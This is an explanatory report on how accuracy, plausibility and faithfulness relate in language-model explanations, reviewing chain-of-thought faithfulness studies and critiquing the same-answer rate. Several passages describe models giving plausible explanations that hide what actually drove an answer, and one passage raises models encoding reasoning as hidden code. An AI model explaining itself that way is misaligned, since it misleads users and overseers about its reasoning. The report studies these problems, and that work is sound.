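# How accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness relate in language model explanations

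## What do accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness mean, and can they come apart?

A large language model learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and generates new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question and, on request, give reasons for its answer. Researchers call these reasons a self-explanation or a rationale. People read self-explanations to decide whether to trust an answer, to find the source of a mistake, or to check whether the model relied on something it should have ignored, such as a job applicant's sex. An explanation is of little use for that last purpose unless it matches what actually happened in the model.

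Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Measuring it requires an answer key but not the model's explanations. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a short opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), is often cited for the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.) Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many papers treated the two properties as one, or tested one without naming it. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. Suppose the forecast rests on the defendant's postcode but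 the explanation cites earlier convictions. A faithful explanation would have let the judge see the postcode and reject the forecast, and a clumsy one might have made the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because it does neither.

Jacovi and Goldberg drew two rules for research from this. People should not score faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. Tests of faithfulness also should not use the correct answers, since wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar distinction from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who defines faithfulness by the model's own decision process and treats a correct argument for the right answer as separate. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for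 treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

Plausibility is easier to score, because people can say how convincing they find an explanation. Some studies ask for ratings, and some use a second language model as the judge. Others compare the words a model points to with the words human annotators marked as evidence. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) describes how the annotators in such datasets justify the true answer. This makes the plausibility score depend partly on accuracy, because a model that answers wrongly will probably point to other words and score lower, even if a reader might have found its explanation persuasive.

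### Forms of explanation

An explanation can be a highlight or free text. A highlight is a selection of words from the input. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a film review, "The movie was boring but visually ok". If a model classes the review as negative, the highlight might be "boring". A separate technique can compute highlights from the model's workings, or the model can list the words itself. A free-text explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences and can include facts that are not in the input. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the task is to decide whether a dog running on a track contradicts the claim that it is running around its yard. The free-text explanation is that people do not usually have a race track in their yard, which no highlight could express.

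Explanations also differ in when the model writes them. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. A model writes a post-hoc explanation for an answer that is already settled. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) represents post-hoc output as *y* ⊕ *ε* and chain-of-thought output as *ε* ⊕ *y*, where *y* is the answer, *ε* is the explanation and ⊕ means putting one text after another.

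But a model may in effect have fixed its answer before it wrote the first step. The steps then justify the answer after the fact, even though they appear before it.

### Dependence and disclosure

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a written explanation can be faithful to what produced the answer. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written steps, and explanatory faithfulness means that the text correctly reports the factors behind the answer. This report uses the plainer terms "dependence" for the first and "disclosure" for the second.

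Researchers test dependence by deleting or altering some of the steps and checking whether the answer changes. A cruder measure, the same-answer rate, is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Researchers test disclosure by making a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to the question. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the edit. It should also leave out anything that did not affect the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) includes both requirements, defining a faithful model as one whose explanations often cite concepts with large effects on the answer and seldom cite those with negligible effects. Siegel and colleagues point out that without the second requirement, a model could score perfectly by copying out the entire question.

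One of their examples shows that a post-hoc explanation can do well on disclosure even though the answer does not depend on it at all. The model reads that three people are riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and has to say whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. It answers that the text leaves this open. The researchers then insert one word to make the horses "joyous", and the model answers that the text contradicts the claim. It explains that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. The logic is odd, but the explanation discloses the word that changed the answer. However, a language model produces text from left to right, and this one wrote its explanation after the answer, so deleting the explanation or turning it into nonsense would not change the answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that only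 reasoning that comes before the answer can be causally faithful.

The reverse is also possible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical two-part system for judging film reviews, in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those words. A reviewer liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to go with negative reviews, classifies the review as negative on that basis, and passes along only the word "disappointed". The predictor's verdict depends entirely on that word, but the explanation leaves out "Iran", the real reason for the verdict. The explanation still counted as faithful by the standard then usual for highlights, and Jacovi and Goldberg object to that standard.

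Siegel and colleagues give two more reasons to measure the properties separately. First, as models grow stronger, they may solve more tasks without written steps, so on easy questions it may be hard to make the answer depend on those steps. Second, a model might come to use words differently from people, either through gradual drift in meaning or as a kind of hidden code. The answer would then depend on the text, but the text would mislead a human reader.

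Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness differently, into four requirements. A step should be relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer, and the conclusion should depend on the reasoning. The reasoning should also be complete, including every critical cause, and sound, following correct standards of inference. The first two requirements amount roughly to dependence and the third to disclosure. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but a few lines later they call the four requirements jointly necessary. If an explanation must be sound to count as faithful, faithful explanations will tend to accompany right answers by definition, and we would learn little about models from a correlation between the two. The definition used here leaves soundness out, so a model that multiplies where it should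 add, and shows that it did so, has explained itself faithfully.

### One question, eight outcomes

An invented question helps show that accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness are independent. Which of Rome, New York and Madrid is furthest north? Rome is, at a latitude of about 42 degrees, while New York and Madrid are both just under 41. Many people would guess New York. Suppose the prompt sometimes includes a note from the user naming a city, and that we somehow know what produced each of the model's answers.

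| What produced the answer | Answer | Explanation | Right? | Convincing? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled latitudes | Rome | Rome is at 42 degrees, the others just under 41 | yes | yes | yes |
| The user's note | Rome | Rome is at 42 degrees, the others just under 41 | yes | yes | no |
| The user's note | Rome | Your note named Rome | yes | no | yes |
| The user's note | Rome | Italy is a peninsula | yes | no | no |
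| A comparison of winters | New York | New York has much the coldest winters | no | yes | yes |
| The user's note | New York | New York has much the coldest winters | no | yes | no |
| The user's note | New York | Your note named New York | no | no | yes |
| The user's note | New York | New York has the tallest buildings | no | no | no |

All eight combinations occur, so even two of the properties together don't guarantee the third. The first two rows have identical answers and explanations, but only one of the explanations is faithful. Reading them can't show which one, so a researcher would have to change or remove the note and see what the model did.

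The "convincing" column depends on the reader. The argument from winters would not persuade a geographer, but it might persuade someone who has been through a cold January in New York. The column also concerns how well an explanation supports the answer. "Your note named Rome" is a believable account of what the model did, but a poor reason to think that Rome is the right answer. If a study asks raters "does this make sense?" without saying whether it means the account or the support, the ratings will mix the two judgments.

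### What a correlation coefficient says

Although one of these properties can be high while another is low, they might still tend to rise and fall together across the models and questions that researchers test. A correlation coefficient measures how strong that tendency is.

Suppose four invented models have accuracies of 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and faithfulness scores of 10, 11, 12 and 40 on some scale. To calculate Pearson's *r*, one multiplies each model's distance above or below the average accuracy by its distance above or below the average faithfulness, then adds up the products. Dividing the sum by a measure of how widely the two sets of scores spread keeps *r* between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 that there is no straight-line tendency, though there could be a curved one. For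 these four models, *r* is about 0.81 rather than 1 because the last model's jump to 40 keeps the points from lying on a straight line.

Spearman's *ρ* (rho) is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks. The models have the same order on accuracy as on faithfulness, so *ρ* is exactly 1. The two figures differ because Pearson's coefficient takes account of the size of the differences between models, while Spearman's takes account only of their order. One unusual model can therefore change Pearson's coefficient much more than Spearman's, and the choice between them can matter when there are only a handful of models.

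*R*², here about 0.65, is the square of Pearson's *r* when there are only two variables. Statisticians interpret it as the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an *R*² of only 0.09, or 9 per cent of the variation. Because squaring removes the sign, *R*² alone does not show whether two properties rise together or one falls as the other rises. None of the three coefficients can establish cause, since accuracy and faithfulness might both go up because models got bigger.

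The choice of data point matters at least as much as the choice of correlation coefficient. In a model-level correlation, each point is one model's average scores, as with the four models above, while in an item-level correlation it is one model's answer to one question. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a positive item-level correlation between accuracy and faithfulness just means that right answers have more faithful explanations, on average, than wrong ones.

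Results at the two levels can differ. Inferring a fact about individuals from a correlation between group averages is called the ecological fallacy (Torres and Rouson, 2024, *Investigating the ecological fallacy through sampling distributions constructed from finite populations*). *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* describes the classic case, from the sociologist W. S. Robinson's work on the United States. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents had higher literacy, but among individuals, the foreign-born were less likely to be literate.

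A table of made-up numbers in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, an epidemiology paper, shows that two variables can be positively correlated across groups but negatively correlated within them. Sixteen individuals are split into four groups of four, and each individual has a score on variables A and B. The group averages correlate at 0.998, but the individual scores correlate at −0.07 when pooled and between −0.87 and −0.98 within each group. Suppose each group is a model, each individual is a question, A is the plausibility of the model's explanation and B is its faithfulness. Models whose explanations are more plausible on average would then also give more faithful ones on average, but within any one model, the more plausible an explanation is, the less faithful it tends to be.

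Reversals of this kind are called Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that they are more common than people think, especially when someone draws a conclusion at one level from data at another. People can also make the error in the other direction, by drawing conclusions about groups from data on individuals. So a model-level correlation may help a company choose between two models, but it gives a reader very little guidance on whether to believe a particular explanation. The reader needs item-level evidence for that, preferably from the model in use.

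### Three relations

One question is whether models that get more answers right also give explanations that are more faithful to what produced those answers. This is a separate question for dependence and for disclosure, because a model could write fewer steps that its answer depends on and still disclose more of its reasons. Another question is whether a reader who finds an explanation plausible has any grounds for thinking it faithful. The judge in the recidivism case faces this question.

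Accuracy and plausibility are related if wrong answers tend to come with less plausible explanations. Readers could then use explanations to catch errors, even if the explanations were not faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to illustrate this. It highlights the words that supposedly mattered to the model, but it picks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers when punctuation is highlighted, but they learn nothing about how the model reached those answers.

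## Where did the claim that better models explain less faithfully come from, and does it hold?

The usual source for this claim is *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic. They reported that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they tried. They measured how much a model's answer depended on its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning disclosed what influenced the answer. The models are now several generations old, but researchers still cite the result, sometimes incorrectly. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises it as larger models "generally showing higher faithfulness", the opposite of what Lanham and colleagues concluded.

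### Four ways of tampering with the steps

Most of the experiments used one model with 175 billion parameters, which its developers had further trained on human feedback to behave as a helpful assistant. It answered questions from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, AQuA contains algebra problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service exam. MMLU covers 57 subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the best continuation of a text, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and the researchers then altered them.

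In one test, the researchers cut the chain short, for instance by removing everything after the first sentence, and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the answer was the same as after the full chain, the missing sentences had made no difference. They repeated this for every possible cut and plotted how often the answers matched against how much of the chain was left. The area above that curve gives a single score for each benchmark, which is 0 if cutting never changes an answer and grows as more answers depend on the later steps.

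In another test, the researchers added a mistake to the model's reasoning. In one AQuA question, 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own at least one television, 24 per cent of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model had correctly worked out 7.2 per cent. A second model then changed the 24 to 20 in one of the steps, and the first model continued from there. It got 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. Here the answer clearly depended on the steps. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model writes the rest of the chain itself and could correct the added mistake. Its answer would then depend on the steps even though the test counts it as unaffected.

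Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to investigate why writing out steps raises accuracy. They replaced the chain with rows of dots, which give the model extra computation but no content, and accuracy did not improve. They also reworded the chain, and accuracy hardly changed. The benefit therefore did not seem to come from extra computation alone, or from information hidden in the choice of words.

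| Benchmark | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) | Truncation score | Planted-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

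The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, but less than 10 per cent of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. Lanham and colleagues noticed that the truncation scores had little to do with how much the steps raised accuracy. LogiQA, for example, has the second-highest score, though the steps raised accuracy there by only one point.

The truncation score does fall as the model's accuracy without any steps rises, with a strong Spearman correlation of −0.92 (this report's own calculation from the table). Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model may rely more on its steps when it cannot do the task without them. A simpler explanation is that a model that already gets 96 per cent right without steps has hardly any answers left to change.

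### The V-shaped curve

Lanham and colleagues then asked whether models of other sizes would be more faithful on the benchmarks where this one scored badly. Running every truncation and planted mistake on every model would have taken too much computing, so they compared only each model's answers after a full chain of thought with its answers after none, the most extreme truncation. They measured how often the two answers matched, the same-answer rate, and took a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness.

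They justified the shortcut by saying that it predicted the fuller scores well; for example, it put the eight benchmarks in the same order. That is evidence about differences between benchmarks, but the scaling study compares models, and they report no similar check across models.

The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more often than any other size on six of them (all but AQuA and LogiQA). A graph of how often models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, plotted against model size, is therefore roughly V-shaped, with its low point at 13 billion. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models could not yet use written steps, since the steps improved their accuracy little or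 not at all. They thought the larger models could often reach their answers without written steps.

Lanham and colleagues checked this on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model wrote out its answer instead of choosing from a list. The results exclude the two smallest models, which did not reliably give a whole number. Among the rest, the same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and at any one size it was higher on the easier versions.

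If the same-answer rate measures unfaithfulness, these results mean that someone who needs trustworthy explanations, in medicine for instance, may have to choose a model that gets more answers wrong. Lanham and colleagues said that smaller models may be better when faithful reasoning matters. But they acknowledged that they had no independent way to see how the models actually reasoned, and that an explanation written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

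### Three other families of models

Outsiders could not rerun the study on the same models because Anthropic's public service offered only one size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) instead repeated the scaling experiments with three families of models that anyone can download. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper with a "Reproducibility Certification".

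Llama 2 is the closest match to the original models. It comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on human feedback. The FLAN-T5 models range from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, and the team grouped the 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 with them. These models were trained to follow instructions on more than 1,800 tasks, but not on human preferences. Pythia DPO consists of six small models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's data about which replies people prefer. The team tested all the models on questions from the same eight benchmarks.

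Bentham and colleagues wrote the measure as a formula:

Same-answer rate = (1/|*D*|) × Σ 1[NoCoT(*M*, *x*) = CoT(*M*, *x*)]

*M* is the model, *D* is the set of questions, |*D*| is the number of questions, and *x* is one question. NoCoT is the model's answer without a chain of thought, and CoT is its answer with one. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not, so the formula gives the fraction of questions on which they match.

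At first the original result seemed to hold up. The rate rose with model size in Llama 2, and Bentham and colleagues also found a V-shaped pattern in the Pythia DPO models, though its low point was at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. FLAN-T5 showed no trend on its own, but the rate was higher for FLAN-UL2.

The results differed on the addition problems, where the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the lowest same-answer rate for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. Lanham and colleagues had found that the rate rose steadily with model size. Bentham and colleagues tested 2,000 problems for each combination of digit length and how many numbers were added, but reported results only for Llama 2 because they could not reliably extract answers from the smaller models of the other families. Since Lanham and colleagues had also found higher rates on easier problems, Bentham and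 colleagues expected the upturn to start at smaller model sizes for two-digit sums than for three-digit ones. They saw no such difference, but could easily have missed one with only three sizes of Llama 2.

### Models with a favourite letter

Very small models have high same-answer rates, which is odd because they are too weak to answer the questions and so seem unlikely to have settled on an answer before writing the steps. Bentham and colleagues found that many of them simply prefer one letter.

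TruthfulQA shows this most clearly, because the correct answer in the original file is always A. Without a chain of thought, the smallest Pythia DPO model, with 70 million parameters, scored 100 per cent by choosing A every time. When the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 26 per cent, about what guessing would give.

A model like this gives the same answer with and without reasoning steps because it picks the same letter regardless of the options. When both versions of a question list the options in the same order, its same-answer rate is between 98 and 100 per cent on every benchmark. When the order differs, the same letter usually stands for a different answer, and the rate falls to between 23 and 26 per cent on seven of the eight benchmarks.

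In the first version of the paper, Bentham and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing the same-answer rate under the same order and under different orders. With different orders, the rate was as much as 73 percentage points lower and was closely related to accuracy (*R*² = 0.912, compared with 0.059 for the same order).

The published version takes another approach, because reordering the options and adding a chain of thought at the same time makes it impossible to tell which of them changed the answer. Bentham and colleagues kept the order the same and divided the rate by a measure of letter preference, *N*:

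*N* = (1/|*D*|) × Σ 1[NoCoT(*M*, *x*) = NoCoT(*M*, *x̃*)]

Normalised rate = same-answer rate / *N*

Here *x̃* is the same question with its options shuffled, and *N* is how often the model picks the same letter in both orders without a chain of thought. Dividing by *N* lowered the small models' scores and made the V shape in the Pythia DPO results much shallower. *R*² with accuracy rose from 0.025 before normalisation to 0.740 after it. In this version, *R*² was 0.862 with different orders and no normalisation.

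Bentham and colleagues concluded that researchers should be wary of using the same-answer rate to measure faithfulness, because they found it too crude, being so closely tied to accuracy. They did not accept that a more accurate model must have less faithful chains of thought. They suggested that capable models may store the content of the reasoning steps in their parameters. They also suggested that, if the scores were right, capable models would have to reason differently from people wherever they do well.

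Their published tables give reason to doubt some of the trends. With the options in their original order, Pythia DPO's average same-answer rate over the eight benchmarks rises from 24 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 30 per cent at 2.8 billion, which would fit the rising half of a V-shaped trend. When the options are shuffled, but kept in the same order both times, the rate falls from 36 to 29 per cent (this report calculated both sets of averages). All these models answer at roughly chance level once the options are shuffled, so growing ability cannot explain either change.

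The FLAN-T5 results have a different problem. In the original order, the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have identical figures on ARC Easy, to two decimal places. The 2.85-billion-parameter model also scores only 28 per cent on ARC Easy but 65 per cent on the harder ARC Challenge. Perhaps someone ran or recorded the smallest model in place of the larger ones. Until someone checks this, the lack of a trend in FLAN-T5 is weak evidence for any conclusion.

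### Why agreement follows accuracy

Most of the link with accuracy follows from arithmetic, so it does not need a psychological explanation. From here on, calculations without a cited source are this report's own.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question twice, and the two attempts have nothing to do with each other. Each is right with probability *p*, and each wrong option is equally likely when the model errs. The attempts agree if both are right, which has probability *p*². They also agree if both are wrong in the same way. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)², and the second error then matches the first one time in three. So the probability of agreement is

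*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/3

| Accuracy of each attempt | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (guessing) | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

Agreement is lowest for a model that guesses, and it rises as the model improves. The calculation doesn't take into account how the model reached its answers. If a model is right nine times in ten, its two attempts would agree 81 per cent of the time even if the second depended completely on written steps.

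A stricter version of the argument does not assume independence or any pattern of errors. If a model is right on a share *a* of the questions without reasoning steps and on a share *c* with them, it must give the same answer on at least *a* + *c* − 1 of them. The large model in Lanham and colleagues' study scored 96 per cent on ARC Easy both ways, so it must have given the same answer on at least 92 per cent of the questions. On AQuA, where it scored 28 per cent without steps and 43 per cent with them, the minimum is zero.

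Agreement is tied even more closely to accuracy on addition problems, because two wrong answers to the same sum rarely match. Independent attempts therefore agree only slightly more often than *a* × *c*. Larger models are better at addition, and models of all sizes are better at easy sums, so we would expect both of Lanham and colleagues' addition results even if the models relied on their steps throughout.

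The two sides of the V therefore probably have different causes. Letter preference can explain the high rates among small models, at least in the families that Bentham and colleagues tested for it. They could not test Anthropic's small models. Accuracy can explain the rise among large models.

The Llama 2 tables provide a check on the second half of this. If attempts with and without steps were independent, they would give the same answer with probability *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)/3. The next table compares that figure with the measured same-answer rate, averaged over six benchmarks. It leaves out AQuA, which has five options, and TruthfulQA, where the number of options varies.

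| Llama 2 size | Same order, measured (%) | Same order, expected (%) | Different orders, measured (%) | Different orders, expected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 61.3 | 37.4 | 53.6 | 37.1 |
| 13 billion | 64.4 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 43.0 |
| 70 billion | 70.5 | 53.3 | 68.4 | 53.5 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the measured rate rises by about 9 points when the options are in the same order and by about 15 points when the orders differ. In both cases, a rise of about 16 points would be expected from the increase in accuracy alone. So the rise that looks like declining faithfulness is no larger than greater accuracy would produce by itself.

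All the measured rates are well above the expected ones, partly because questions vary in difficulty, so not all of the gap is evidence that the models ignore their steps. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest is right 62.5 per cent of the time. The formula predicts that its independent attempts would agree 44 per cent of the time, but they would actually agree 62.5 per cent of the time. A preference for certain letters also raises agreement when the answer options stay in the same order.

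The gap also narrows as the expected rate approaches 100 per cent, because less room remains. As a share of that room, the gap is 38, 37 and 37 per cent for the three model sizes with the same order, and 26, 27 and 32 per cent with different orders. The rise with different orders might be a faint sign that larger models depend less on their steps. But Bentham and colleagues also found that larger models keep the same answer more often when only the order of the options changes, which would produce the same rise.

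### What the normalised rate measures

Dividing by *N* was supposed to remove the effect of letter preference. It does, but it also ties the score more closely to accuracy. Three imaginary models show how, on questions with four options:

| Model | Same-answer rate | *N* | Normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

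The perfect model gets by far the worst score. Shuffling the options moves the right answer to a different letter three times in four, so a model that always chooses the right answer changes its letter just as often. *N* includes these changes of letter, even though the model is still choosing the same answer. Bentham and colleagues describe the normalised rate as comparing the effect of the reasoning steps with the effect of merely shuffling the options, but for a good model the second effect results from continuing to choose the right answer.

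The same reasoning applies to less extreme cases. If a model chooses by the content of the options and does not favour any letter, *N* is 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so the normalised rate is four times the ordinary one. By the earlier formula for agreement, the normalised rate is then 1.33 at 50 per cent accuracy and 3.25 at 90 per cent. If a model ignores the content of the options, and the reasoning steps do not change how it picks letters, its normalised rate is 1 however strongly it prefers one letter. The normalisation therefore groups the models that cannot do the task at the bottom and spreads the others out above them, largely by accuracy.

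Bentham and colleagues' slides describe *N* slightly differently, as how often the model gives "the same answer" for different orderings. If that meant the same option instead of the same letter, the perfect model would score 1 and the model that always picks A would score 4. Normalisation would then make small models look worse, but it made them look better. The definition in the paper therefore fits the results, and the wording on the slides is probably loose.

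The paper's tables do not list *N*, but its range can be estimated from them. Without a chain of thought, the largest Llama 2 model gets 93 per cent of ARC Easy right. If it does as well after the options are shuffled, it is right both times on at least 86 per cent of the questions, and on a quarter of those the right answer keeps its letter. That puts *N* between about 0.22 and 0.35. The model's same-answer rate is 0.91, so its normalised rate must be between about 2.6 and 4.2. For the smallest Pythia DPO model, *N* should be close to 1, so its rate of 0.99 hardly changes. The small model looked slightly less faithful than the large one before normalisation, but afterwards the large one looks at least two and a half times worse. A plot in the appendix shows that larger models generally repeat the letter less often and the answer more often.

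So the *R*² of 0.740 is partly a result of the normalisation. The figures for different orders, 0.912 and 0.862, show an even closer relationship without any division by *N*. They come from plain agreement once letter preference is removed, as the formula for agreement would lead us to expect.

A sound measure of faithfulness could correlate closely with accuracy, because more accurate models might really depend less on their steps. But the same-answer rate would be high for accurate models whether or not they did. I think Bentham and colleagues were right to distrust it, but how the rate is calculated is a better reason for distrust than its correlation with accuracy.

 

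### What the same-answer rate can still show

Changed answers do carry some information, because the same-answer rate falls when written steps improve accuracy enough. On AQuA in Lanham and colleagues' study, the steps raised a model's accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of its answers must have changed. In the Llama 2 results with options in the same order, the same-answer rate is higher for the largest model than for the smallest on six of the eight benchmarks. The exceptions are AQuA and MMLU, where the steps raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 and 12 points and did nothing for the smallest.

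Some answers would change even if the reasoning steps had no effect. Both teams generated chains of thought with some randomness, so the same model can reach different answers on two runs of the same question. Working out how many changes the steps caused also requires knowing how often two runs under the same conditions disagree. Lanham and colleagues plotted a similar baseline in an appendix on rewording, showing how often two independent chains would lead to the same answer by chance. They describe no such baseline for the scaling study.

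An unchanged answer is much less informative. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head and then again on paper should get 408 both times, but the match does not show that they ignored the paper. Similarly, a model with a high same-answer rate may be ignoring its steps, or it may be using them to reach an answer it could also have reached without them.

Even if the model does ignore the written steps, they could still be a faithful account of its reasoning, like the earlier explanation about the joyous horses. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes this point about easy questions, where the same internal reasoning may produce both the steps and the final answer.

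The post also objects to counting a model as unfaithful when it resists a planted mistake. In its analogy, a person is asked which language most people speak in Paris, but a machine forces them to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, releasing them just before the last word of the answer. If they then say "French", they contradict what the machine made them say, but it would be strange to accuse them of hiding their reasons. Larger models have learned more facts, so this conflict will arise more often for them, and a test that counts "Italian" as the faithful answer will give them lower scores.

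Comparisons between models make more sense when the models are similarly accurate, both with and without steps. Researchers could also look only at questions that each model gets wrong without steps, since a right answer with steps can't be a repeat of the first answer. Neither approach would measure disclosure. In the earlier example about Rome, the same-answer rate would not show whether the explanation mentioned the user's note or gave a made-up reason about latitudes.

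## Do answers depend less on the written steps as models improve?

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can build on one another before the next token comes out. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and continue from there. Similarly, most people could multiply 17 by 24 in their heads, but hardly anyone could multiply two twenty-digit numbers without paper. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) cites theoretical work on why writing down intermediate results helps with serial problems, in which each operation needs the result of the one before.

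If this is right, answers should depend more on the written steps as models improve, then less once models can do the task without those steps. Lanham and colleagues interpreted their V-shaped curve in roughly this way. The drop in dependence should come later for harder tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared different tasks using one model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. They then corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model ended up with a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so corrupted steps led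 to wrong answers more often on tasks where the model was less accurate.

This comparison mixes task difficulty with the kind of corruption, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operators on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two sets. They therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements led to wrong answers only 6.5 per cent of the time on GSM8K, while altered numbers did so 64.5 per cent of the time on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and 0.8 per cent to the kind of corruption. But false statements seem to have led to wrong answers no more than about 24 per cent of the time on the same arithmetic task, which is hard to reconcile with that attribution. Difficulty clearly matters, but on hard arithmetic the kind of corruption matters a good deal too.

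### Letters in boxes

With ordinary benchmark questions, researchers don't know in advance which intermediate results a model needs or how an altered step should change the answer. Xin avoided this problem by using an artificial task. Four boxes each hold one of the letters A to D. The prompt gives the starting arrangement and a list of swaps, and the model writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaces one written arrangement with a different one and lets the model continue. The invented example below has four swaps, with the edit at step 2.

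| Step | Correct chain | Chain with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | C D A B (edited) |
| 3. Swap boxes 1 and 4 | D C A B | B D A C |
| 4. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | D C B A | B D C A |

A model that works from the edited arrangement should answer B D C A. The follows-edit rate is the share of edited problems on which the later steps and the answer both match the edit. If the model answers D C B A instead, it has repaired the chain. Any other answer means the model lost track or its output was unreadable.

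Xin used 300 problems at each of six lengths, from 2 to 24 swaps. The models were Qwen3 in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and eight snapshots of OLMo 2 models, most from partway through training. Xin tested each size of Qwen3 in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a version post-trained to follow instructions. That makes 24 models, but Xin counts 25, apparently including a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model.

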